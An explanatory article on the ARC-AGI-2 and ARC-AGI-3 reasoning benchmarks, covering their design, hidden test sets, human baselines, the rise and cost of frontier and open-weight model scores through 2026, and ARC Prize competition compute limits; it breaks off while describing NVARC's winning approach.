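# ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores and costs as signposts for AI timelines

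## What do ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 test?

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are tests of artificial intelligence (AI) from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that the AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024. People can solve the puzzles without training, but the AI systems available when each test came out failed nearly all of them. ARC-AGI-2, released on 24 March 2025, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. "ARC" stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and "AGI" for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

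Frontier models, the strongest general AI models of their time, scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2 at its release and under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By December 2026 they had closed most of the gap on both. Forecasters have followed these gains and their cost as possible evidence of how soon general AI might arrive. How useful that evidence is depends first on what the tests measure.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

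Chollet set out the idea behind these benchmarks in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that AI researchers measured skill at tasks they knew in advance. A developer can produce that kind of skill by writing knowledge of the task into the system or by training it on unlimited data, and neither method shows that the system could cope with anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how little prior knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at something new.

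The definition has three main ingredients. *Priors* are whatever the system already knows about a task before it starts. *Experience* is the relevant, new information that it picks up in practice (hearing the same thing twice counts once). *Generalization difficulty* is how far the eventual test departs from the practice. Chollet made these precise by borrowing a notion from computer science, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Take the shortest program that solves some task. Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies, and experience is the share that practice adds. Generalization difficulty is the share still missing if all one has is the starting system and the simplest program that fits the practice examples. Each task then contributes roughly

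$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the full measure is an average over many tasks, with more weight on tasks that people value. If two systems reach the same skill from the same starting knowledge, the one that practised less is the more intelligent. If the exam looks just like the practice, generalization difficulty is zero and a high mark is no evidence of intelligence at all.

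Nobody can compute shortest programs in general, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't be used to score a machine directly. Chollet listed the lack of a number for generalization difficulty among the weaknesses of his first test, and he did not present the definition as the only valid one. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Under that milder claim, the tests are still interesting, but a system could do very well on them and still lack other things that people call intelligence.

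To compare people and machines fairly, a test has to hold prior knowledge roughly equal. Chollet therefore relied only on what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the assumptions that humans seem to have from birth or very early childhood: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have an inside, an outside and a direction. The tasks don't use words, arrows or pictures of things like cats.

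### A grid task from examples to answer

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the 2019 test, which now goes by the name ARC-AGI-1. A task shows a few pairs of grids, usually three, each with an input and the output that some unstated rule makes of it. Then comes a test input alone, and the solver has to construct the missing output, including its height and width. Grids run up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten colours, which the data files code as the digits 0 to 9. ARC Prize's *Official Guide* gives a miniature example, with 0 as the background:

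| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Every example input has one coloured cell, and every output is a full grid of that colour. The answer is therefore 8 8 / 8 8. None of the examples contains colour 8 or a coloured cell at the bottom right, so the solver can't copy the answer and has to infer that the rule applies to any colour and position. All three examples also fit the rule "fill the grid only if the coloured cell is in the left-hand column", but people choose the simpler rule, which is correct here. Because real tasks can be ambiguous in this way, a solver gets two attempts at each test input. An attempt counts only if every cell is correct.

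By Chollet's own measure, the miniature task is nearly worthless as a test. The shortest program that fits the examples, something like "paint every cell with the largest number in the grid", also solves the test input, so the task's generalization difficulty is about zero. Real tasks are more complex. One ARC-AGI-2 task contains coloured rectangles with holes, next to other shapes that also have holes. The rectangles are a legend, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. The legend exists only in that task, and the solver has to notice that it is a legend.

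### What ARC-AGI-2 made harder

Chollet and colleagues argued in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) for replacing ARC-AGI-1, mainly because brute-force search could solve many of its tasks. In the first competition, held in 2020 on the data-science site Kaggle, the winning entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks. All the entries together solved 49%, mostly through variations on brute-force program search. This method tries enormous numbers of combinations of simple grid operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, and keeps any combination that turns each example input into its output. Chollet and colleagues concluded that close to half of the test might reward computing power rather than the efficient abstraction they wanted to measure.

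ARC Prize dealt with this by removing from the new evaluation sets every task that an entry had solved in 2020, and by writing new tasks that combine several rules. Combining rules makes search much harder because the number of candidate programs multiplies with every step. With 100 operations, there are 100 one-step programs but ten billion five-step ones. In one new task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one after another, and where each lands depends on the one before. In a third, shapes stack to the left or right depending on the colour of their outline. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch that reasoning systems, meaning models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, could consistently find and apply a single global rule but struggled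 when rules interacted or changed with context.

Scores fell sharply from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. The 2020 winner, a search program, went from 17% to 1.6%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its medium setting, went from 53% to 3%. Both scores fell partly because ARC Prize discarded tasks that search programs could solve and designed new ones around weaknesses it had studied in reasoning systems. A near-zero starting score on such a test is therefore better evidence of what current systems get wrong than of how long they will keep getting it wrong. ARC Prize also conceded that brute-force search with unlimited resources would eventually solve the test, which is one reason it has since published a cost per task next to each score.

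The tasks are also harder for people. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people, who took 2.7 minutes on average to complete a task, whereas many ARC-AGI-1 tasks had taken almost no thought. The average participant solved 66% of the tasks they attempted. Performance had no clear statistical relationship with any background the participants reported, whether in programming, mathematics or puzzle-solving.

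### A game without rules

A grid task gives the solver all the information at once. Chollet called this a limitation in 2019, since people often solve real problems by trying something and watching what happens. ARC-AGI-3 is built around that kind of experimentation. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities the benchmark is meant to test: exploring, building a model of how a world works, working out what the goal is, and planning a route to it.

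Each game, or environment, is a series of levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game allows only some of the moves from one short list. According to ARC Prize's documentation, four usually correspond to up, down, left and right, a fifth varies by game (rotate, pick up, execute), and a sixth is a click on a chosen cell. There is also an undo and a reset. The screen shows no text, and nobody states the rules or the object of the game. At launch, the standing instruction to AI models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise only explained how to send a move.

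One of the public ARC-AGI-3 games is labelled ls20, a code used because a name would be a hint. The screen shows a maze from above. The player must match the colour, shape and rotation of a target and reach it before energy runs out (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*). *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper on software that learns the rules of such games, calls the pieces player, key, rotator, door and wall. Stepping on the right object alters the key, and the door accepts only a key of the right shape. None of these words appears on the screen, which shows only coloured blocks. A newcomer has to press a direction, see which block moves, run into a wall, and notice that a row of purple dots at the top gets shorter with every step. Only then can they suspect that the dots are energy and that the odd symbol in the corridor does something useful.

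In July 2025, Sawtell-Rickson gave ChatGPT a frame of the game ls20 and asked for a description. ChatGPT listed the objects well, but mislabelled three red squares in the corner as the buttons that close or minimise a window. The squares presumably represent the three lives the game allows. After a single move, ChatGPT was wrong about what had changed.

Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The first is a tutorial, and the designers accept that random moves will sometimes complete it, although their limit for random play was 1 in 10,000. On the first level of the game ls20, the chance is 1 in 355. To keep the games novel, they treated two as probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of moves a player makes on each level with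 the number people needed. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, but a player who wins by trying everything scores very low.

### Hidden items, human solvers and verified scores

A test of how systems handle new problems stops working once they have seen those problems. ARC Prize therefore divides each test into sets and controls who can see each set.

| Set | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Who sees it |
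|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks | 25 games | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 120 tasks | 55 games | Commercial models, over their makers' servers |
| Private | 120 tasks | 55 games | Competition entries, plus a few trusted parties |

ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set because outsiders can't run these models offline, so it has to send the test items to the developer's servers. The developer must agree to retain none of the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some items could leak over time. Competition entries, which have a fixed compute limit, run without internet access, so the private set can stay secret.

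Systems can score much higher on public tasks than on hidden ones. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, from ARC Prize, reports that the 2020 winner scored 39% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks and 17% on its semi-private ones. Over-preparation explains at most part of that gap, because the public tasks were also easier. In ARC-AGI-2, average human accuracy differs by only about one percentage point across the three evaluation sets, so a gap between a system's public and hidden scores is clearer evidence of over-preparation. In ARC-AGI-3, the public and hidden sets again differ in difficulty. Its paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy, as of November 2026, describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The later policy presumably reflects experience with models on both sets, but either way a score on the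 public games can't be treated as a score on the hidden ones.

People must be able to solve every item in both benchmarks. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task within two attempts, the same number an AI system gets. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The claim that "humans score 100%" rests on this rule, so it doesn't imply that a typical person can solve every item. A model that scored 70% on ARC-AGI-2 would beat the average participant but fall 30 points short of the official human score.

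ARC Prize verifies a score by running the system itself on hidden items. It does a single run, spends no more than $10,000 on it and calculates the cost from retail prices. By default, the model gets no extra tools such as code execution. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, among others, and says that donors get no access to hidden items and no say over publication. Three outside academics, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, review the method but not each result. Because a score comes from one run over 120 tasks, a small gap between two models may be noise. Even if the tasks were independent, a score near 50% would have a standard error of between four and five percentage points.

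### The precedent of ARC-AGI-1

ARC scores owe much of their standing as a forecasting tool to the history of ARC-AGI-1, which came before both newer tests. Scores on it hardly rose for years. Language models, which learn to predict text, went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although developers had scaled such models up more than 10,000-fold. Competition entries did better, scoring 20% in 2020 and about 34% by early 2024. Later in 2024 the best of them passed 50%, mainly by adjusting a model to each new task during the test.

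In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% when OpenAI gave it 172 times as much computation. The higher score cost thousands of dollars per task. Chollet, who had long argued that scaling up language models would not produce this kind of ability, called the result a breakthrough in adapting to novel tasks, but said that passing the test did not amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks.

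OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different system, and it scored 53% on the same set at its medium setting. But the jump was real, and models that reason before they answer proved to be a lasting change. At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize described its first test as the only one to have pinpointed the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". A year later, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) went further and credited the earlier tests with predicting major breakthroughs, including coding agents.

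### What a good signpost has to do

A signpost, or leading indicator, is a measurement that changes before the development it is meant to predict. ARC scores are useful signposts only if they have properties that a test's difficulty alone does not guarantee.

A useful signpost has to change before the wider development it signals, and for a reason connected with that development. ARC-AGI-1 scores arguably did so once, but that was a single jump, and the test's makers drew the lesson from it afterwards. In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC's validity was not established, meaning nobody had shown that a good score predicts good performance at anything else. He proposed to study this first in people, and then in AI systems once some of them could solve ARC.

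A benchmark also has to separate systems from one another. Chollet and colleagues call the range of scores over which a difference is meaningful "signal bandwidth". They regard anything below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, and all seven systems in their 2025 table scored between 0.9% and 3%. So in the benchmark's first months, its scores showed that every system did poorly but couldn't be used to rank them.

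A signpost must also resist preparation, or scores may rise only because people prepared for the test. Chollet's standard was that nobody should be able to practise for it in advance. ARC-AGI-1 did not meet that standard, even though some of its tasks were hidden. Four competitions reused the same 100 hidden tasks and gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them, and each score revealed a little about the tasks.

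The test must also not saturate immediately, with scores so near the top that they no longer distinguish between systems. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. By the time of the o3 result, a large ensemble of cheap competition entries could also reach 81% on its private set. ARC Prize now expects to release a new version roughly every year, partly because hidden items become less secret with use. Forecasters therefore get a series of short records on different scales, and scoring 3% on one version is not the same achievement as scoring 3% on the next.

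## How fast did frontier models improve on ARC-AGI-2?

Frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% in April 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026. Most of that rise happened within about three months, between mid-November 2025, when the best commercial model scored under 18%, and the end of February 2026, when the record was 84.6%.

The table lists the main scores on the semi-private set, the 120 hidden tasks that ARC Prize sends to commercial models. The reasoning setting controls how much intermediate text a model writes before it answers, and each developer names its settings differently. Several rows between July 2025 and July 2026 come from reports of ARC Prize's leaderboard rather than from ARC Prize's own posts. From June 2026, most scores and dates come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that omits costs and settings, so many later cells contain a dash.

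| Date | Model | Reasoning setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Medium | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Jun 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 16,000 thinking tokens | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | Thinking | 16.0% | $2.17 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | High | 9.9% | $0.73 |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | High | 17.6% | $1.17 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | — | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | Deep Think | 45.1% | $77 (provisional) |
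| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64,000 thinking tokens | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro inside Poetiq's software | Refinement loop | 54% | $31 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | X-High | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | High | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 69.2% | $3.47 |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgraded) | Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | High (presumed) | 77.1% | $0.96 |
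| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | X-High | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| About Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | — | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | — | 89.2% | — |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | — | 92.5% | — |
| 15 Jul 2026 | Inkling (open-weight) | — | 36.5% | $0.64 |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Max | 90.4% | — |
| 2 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 | — | 95.0% | — |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | — | 95.8% | — |

### From 3% to 18%

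ARC-AGI-2 scores from the benchmark's first months gave forecasters little information. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that o3 scored 1.9% on its low setting and 2.9% on medium, a difference of about one task. On the high setting, o3 returned answers for only 15 of the 120 tasks, and ARC Prize kept the run off its leaderboard. ARC Prize normally counts missing answers as wrong, so a low score from that period can partly reflect timeouts on long calculations.

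By June, o3 had scored 6.5% on its high setting, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 led with 8.6%. In ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, Knoop took the uniformly poor results as a strong sign that all these systems shared limitations, and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. Companies don't publish enough about their methods to show whether new ideas arrived. But the models that passed 80% the following February were still reasoning systems, so any limitation that such systems shared in June was overcome within about eight months.

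In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly double the previous best. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 9.9% a month later, but it cost $0.73 per task compared with Grok 4's $2.17, according to the leaderboard figures that Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, collected that September. A single ranking can mislead here because neither model beat the other on both score and cost. ARC Prize tracks progress using the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. Smaller versions of GPT-5 extended the frontier to lower scores and costs. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* lists GPT-5 Mini at 4.4% for $0.20 per task and GPT-5 Nano at 2.5% for $0.03, though ARC Prize regards scores under 5% as noise.

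### Why one model has several scores

A reasoning model writes out its working in small units of text called tokens, and the developer charges for each one. With a larger token allowance, the model can propose more rules for a puzzle, check them against the examples and abandon approaches that fail. Some systems also run many chains of reasoning in parallel and take a vote. More reasoning costs more money, so one model can appear on ARC Prize's chart as several connected points, one for each setting. Knoop concluded that developers can "buy" accuracy, and that a score published without its cost is marketing.

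More thinking time brings diminishing returns. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the connected points typically flatten out as thinking time grows. The o3 tests suggest why. The answers o3 returned early were more often right, and where the medium and high settings solved the same task, high used more tokens. Extra computation is wasted on tasks a model can already do, and many of the others it can't solve however much computation it uses. In an extreme case from the older ARC-AGI-1 set, Gemini 3 Pro solved a task with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of Google's model that reasons at much greater length, used 138,000.

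Sometimes the extra money bought nothing measurable. In June 2025 o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3, cost nine times as much per task as o3 on high and scored lower, 4.9% against 6.5%. In December GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 on its X-High setting and gained 1.3 percentage points, or one and a half tasks out of 120. (Half tasks occur because some tasks have two test inputs, and a solver can presumably get credit for one of them.)

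ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 88.3% on the semi-private set at the High setting and 90.4% at Max. On the 120 public tasks, Max solved eight that High missed, and High solved three that Max missed. If more reasoning only ever added solutions, Max would have solved those three as well, so part of any small gap between neighbouring settings is luck. At scores near 90%, the standard error from a 120-task test is close to three points.

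The leaderboard's curves also stop at about $83 per task, because it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run on all 120 tasks. The Deep Think preview of November 2025 came close to that limit. TBPN Digest's *Google launches Gemini 3 doubling state of the art on ARC-AGI v2* (2025) lists it at $77 per task, a provisional figure that ARC Prize estimated from the price of Gemini 3 Pro. We therefore don't know what a system could have scored in 2025 with a much larger budget.

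### Poetiq's refinement loop

A company other than the model's developer can also raise a model's score by spending more per task. The start-up Poetiq did this on ARC-AGI-2 by building software around Google's Gemini 3 Pro without changing the model itself. The score rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. ARC Prize (2025) verified the result.

Poetiq's software is a *refinement loop*, which repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. As The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes it, the software prompts the model to write a program that turns each example input into its output, then runs the program and checks the results. If the program fails, the model receives the error and tries to fix the program. The software repeats this process in several independent runs and combines their answers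 into the final ones.

The method suits ARC tasks unusually well because each task includes example pairs that can be used to test a candidate program. A program that gets one of the pairs wrong can't be the rule, and checking this takes almost no compute. A wrong rule can still fit all the examples, which is presumably one reason to combine several runs. Many practical problems lack such a check. ARC Prize noted in the same review that the loops it had seen were specific to one domain, and that the underlying model still had to know enough about that domain. Poetiq replied that the ARC solver is specialised but the system that produced it is meant for general use.

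Going from 31% to 54% means solving about 28 more tasks, and the full run cost about $3,600 more, or roughly $130 for each extra task solved. Poetiq reported similar accuracy from the same loop around Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. An earlier loop by Eric Pang, from September 2025, was much cheaper. It had Grok 4 write Python programs and build up a library of useful pieces, which raised the score from 16% to 26% and the cost per task from $2.17 to $3.97. That is about $18 for each extra task solved, though Pang started from a lower score, where easier tasks were presumably still unsolved.

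In December, Poetiq's loop became the first verified system to pass 50%, scoring 54%. A few days later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on X-High at $1.90 per task, with no outside software. The difference in scores is well within the noise, but Poetiq's system cost sixteen times as much. ARC Prize had expected such refinements to be built into commercial models, though whether that explains GPT-5.2's score isn't public. The episode suggests that an expensive record set with added software can be an early sign of what a model will soon do on its own.

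The Poetiq case also shows why public-set scores need care. The Decoder reported in late November that Poetiq's system had beaten the human average of 60%, and on Christmas Day that it had reached 75% using GPT-5.2, at under $8 per task. Both scores were on public tasks, so neither belongs in the table above. When ARC Prize ran the Gemini version on hidden tasks, it scored 54%.

### The winter jump

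The larger gains came from new models, which raised the whole curve of score against cost, starting with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It scored 31.1% at $0.81 per task, while the next-best model, GPT-5.1, scored 17.6% at $1.17, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*. Three months later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% at $0.96.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 55 more tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, and the full run cost about $18 more. Poetiq's loop had added half as many tasks for $3,600. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news article on the release, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored much higher than Gemini 3 Pro on a different group of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while using roughly the same number of tokens. So the improvement seems to have come from a better model and not from longer reasoning. It is less clear whether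 the model gained broader ability or was trained on puzzles similar to ARC's, as ARC Prize had already suspected of Gemini 3.

Google also upgraded Deep Think in February 2026, and the new version scored 84.6% at $13.62 per task. The blogger thezvi reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the new Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, not a separate model. If so, the two February scores come from the same model with different amounts of reasoning. With longer reasoning, it solved nine more tasks for about fourteen times the cost, or about $170 for each extra task.

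GPT-5.5 then reached exactly 85.0% in the spring, at $1.87 per task. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* describes it as displacing Deep Think, though the margin was only half a task. The drop in cost was more meaningful, a factor of seven within a few months. Claude Fable 5 was the first model clearly past 85%, scoring 89.2% on 9 June. The 85% threshold matters because it is also the mark for the ARC Prize Grand Prize. However, that award applies only to competition entries, which had reached 24% in December 2025 under much tighter limits.

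Some releases brought only small gains. Claude Opus 4.8, around the start of June, scored only three points higher than Opus 4.6 had in February, at a somewhat lower cost. Someone following only Anthropic's models in late May 2026 would have seen a plateau at about 70%, a few days before Fable 5 ended it. Scores have risen in steps that differ by company, and a trend fitted to one developer's models is a poor guide to the next release.

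### Which human score did the models pass?

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists people at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, and no model has reached that. The 100% means that at least two people solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post from the winter of 2025–26, pointed out that this rule is weaker than it sounds, because about a third of tasks have more than one test input and a person counted as having solved a task after getting just one of them right. The human figure of 98% on ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, came from one person who attempted all the private tasks.

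The same post estimated a typical person's score. On average, 4.8 of the 9 or 10 people who attempted each semi-private task solved it, so average accuracy was 53% or a little lower. ARC Prize's own page gives 60% without specifying the set of tasks. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper's average of 66% covers all the tasks that participants attempted, presumably including easier ones from the public training set. All these figures are imprecise. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that anywhere from two to ten people attempted each task, so dividing by 9 or 10 is only an approximation.

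The choice of human average shifts the dates by only two months. Models matched the 53% estimate in December 2025, when Poetiq's system and GPT-5.2 appeared, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed both 60% and 66% in February 2026.

The human averages probably understate what a patient person could achieve. Participants had 90 minutes and received $5 for each solved task on top of a show-up fee of $115 to $150, so someone trying to earn as much as possible would skip a hard puzzle instead of working at it. GPT-5.2 was already cheaper, at $1.90 per task compared with the $5 a participant earned for each correct answer, even before the show-up fee.

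The post also raised the possibility that people scored so low because many tasks have several equally good answers, only one of which ARC Prize accepts. In that case even a perfect solver would have to guess, and the test would be saturated at a score not far above 50%. The alternative was that each task has one best answer but many people fail to spot it. A solver gets two attempts per test input and can cover two readings of an ambiguous task, so only tasks with three or more readings would hold a perfect solver back. Later scores above 90% mean that few such tasks exist, or that models have learned which answers the designers tend to prefer. After the 84.6% result, a commenter on the page predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 Astra did so nine months later.

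### The last ten points

From June 2026, ARC-AGI-2 was much less informative to forecasters about the strongest models. The top score rose by only eight tasks in five months, from the equivalent of 107 solved by Fable 5 in June to 115 by GPT-6.2 Astra in November. GPT-6 in September was one task behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 in November was two and a half behind. The standard error at that level is about two points, so the ranking of these models means very little.

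Some of the remaining five tasks may be impossible to get right. On ARC-AGI-1, ten models in the list, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored exactly 98.5%. That test has 100 semi-private tasks, so it looks as though one and a half of them have expected answers that no strong model will produce, perhaps because the tasks are ambiguous or contain mistakes. If ARC-AGI-2 has a few tasks like that, its highest achievable score is also below 100%.

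ARC-AGI-2 still separated weaker models in late 2026. Models released that October and November scored from 1.9% (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) to 95.8%. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5%, and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 61.3%. The scores of small or cheap models were therefore still informative, mostly about how quickly other models gained the leading models' abilities.

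### How far behind were open-weight models?

On 15 July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first open-weight production model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) ranked it first among open-weight models from American laboratories. Inkling scored 36.5% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.64 per task, while GPT-5.6, released six days earlier, scored 92.5%.

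The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about Inkling's score in November 2025, so Inkling was roughly eight months behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek did better. The table compares each of four open-weight models with the first frontier system to match or exceed its score.

| Open-weight model | Date | Score | First frontier system at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
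| Inkling | 15 Jul 2026 | 36.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 or Deep Think preview, Nov 2025 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31 Jul 2026 | 61.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | about 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 17 Oct 2026 | 78.1% | Deep Think upgrade, Feb 2026 | about 8 months |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 Nov 2026 | 81.7% | Deep Think upgrade, Feb 2026 | about 9 months |

The lags are upper estimates, since ARC Prize may not have tested the first open-weight model to reach each level. The last two also depend on counting Deep Think, which was an expensive way to run a model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small were around half a year behind GPT-5.5, the first model to reach such scores at an ordinary price.

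The gap between open-weight and leading models shrank from 56 points in July (Inkling and GPT-5.6) to 14 in November (Inkling 2 Small and GPT-6.2 Astra). Much of this was a ceiling effect, because the leading models could gain only a few more points and any open-weight model that kept improving was bound to come closer. The lag in months did not shrink over the same period, which makes it the better measure of how far behind open-weight models were.

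## What can be solved within the ARC Prize compute limits?

ARC Prize entries have to run offline, so open-weight models are the only ready-made language models they can use. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private tasks with about $50 worth of computing. The best entry of 2026 solved 91%, and four teams passed ARC Prize's 85% target. On ARC-AGI-3, the best entry of 2026 scored 72.56%.

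ARC Prize will spend up to $10,000 to test a commercial model, about 200 times the limit for a 2025 competition entry. Leaderboard scores are therefore roughly the best anyone can achieve, while competition scores show what a small team can do with public tools and a few rented processors.

### Offline, open and on fixed hardware

ARC Prize runs its competition on Kaggle. A team submits a notebook, a program that Kaggle runs on its own machines against the hidden tasks. The notebook has no internet connection, so it can't send a task to GPT or Claude, and the team has to supply any neural network it uses along with the notebook.

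On the 2025 competition page, Chollet and colleagues also required teams seeking prize money to put their own code and methods under a public-domain licence such as CC0 or MIT-0. Third-party components could keep their own licences if those allowed public sharing. Since 2025, teams have had to publish their work before they learn their final score, presumably so that no team can find out it has won and then keep its method secret. ARC Prize kept both requirements for 2026.

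During the contest, teams see only their scores on the semi-private set. ARC Prize reports scores on the private set once, after the deadline, so nobody can tune an entry to it. The two scores can differ by a few points. MindsAI, third in 2025, finished at 12.64%, but ARC Prize (2025) also gives 15.42% for its system, presumably from the live leaderboard. The gap is about three tasks out of 120, which could easily be chance.

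### Why the limit was 21 cents per task

In 2025, each submission could use four Nvidia L4 chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each. This was twice the computing power allowed in 2024, and ARC Prize valued it at about $50. According to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), written by a competing team, a submission had 12 hours to work through 240 tasks.

The task count matters because the hidden sets have 120 tasks each, and the limit per task depends on whether a submission covers one set or both:

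$$\frac{\$50}{120} \approx \$0.42 \qquad\qquad \frac{\$50}{240} \approx \$0.21$$

In both years, a notebook runs on the semi-private and private sets together, for a total of 240 tasks. This lets ARC Prize show one score during the contest and hold back the other. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) also counts 240 tasks per run on the 2026 contest machines. The lower cost figure fits the $0.20 per task that ARC Prize reported for the 2025 winner, who must have used nearly the whole allowance. The time limit was 48 processor-hours, or 12 processor-minutes per task.

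The 2025 competition page also listed an efficiency of about $2.50 per task as a condition for the Grand Prize. At that price a run of 240 tasks would cost $600, twelve times the allowance, so in practice the hardware limit was the stricter constraint. The 2026 rules pages did not specify the hardware, which was to be announced later. The $0.21 figure therefore holds for 2025 but may not hold for 2026.

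The limit covers only the final run. A team can train its system for months beforehand on as many processors as it can afford, and the cost per task doesn't include that training.

### How NVARC solved a quarter of the tasks

The 2025 competition ran from 26 March to 3 November and drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. Only three teams scored above 10%.

| Place | Team | Private-set score | Approach |
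|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% | Synthetic puzzles and test-time training |
| 2 | The ARChitects | 16.53% | Diffusion model that reworks its own guesses |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% | Test-time training with many varied copies of each task |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% | — |
| 5 | G. Barbadillo | 6.53% | Search combined with learning |

NVARC was Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, two researchers at the chip company Nvidia. Their system worked in four steps:

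1. They started from a language model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (or weights) that a network learns. This is tiny by commercial standards, but NVIDIA noted that it outperformed far larger and more expensive models.
2. They generated artificial puzzles in the ARC format and trained the model on them before the contest.
3. During the contest run, the system trained the model again on each hidden task, using only the examples in that task.
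4. The system then combined the model's answers with those of a much smaller kind of network, based on the Tiny Recursive Model described below.

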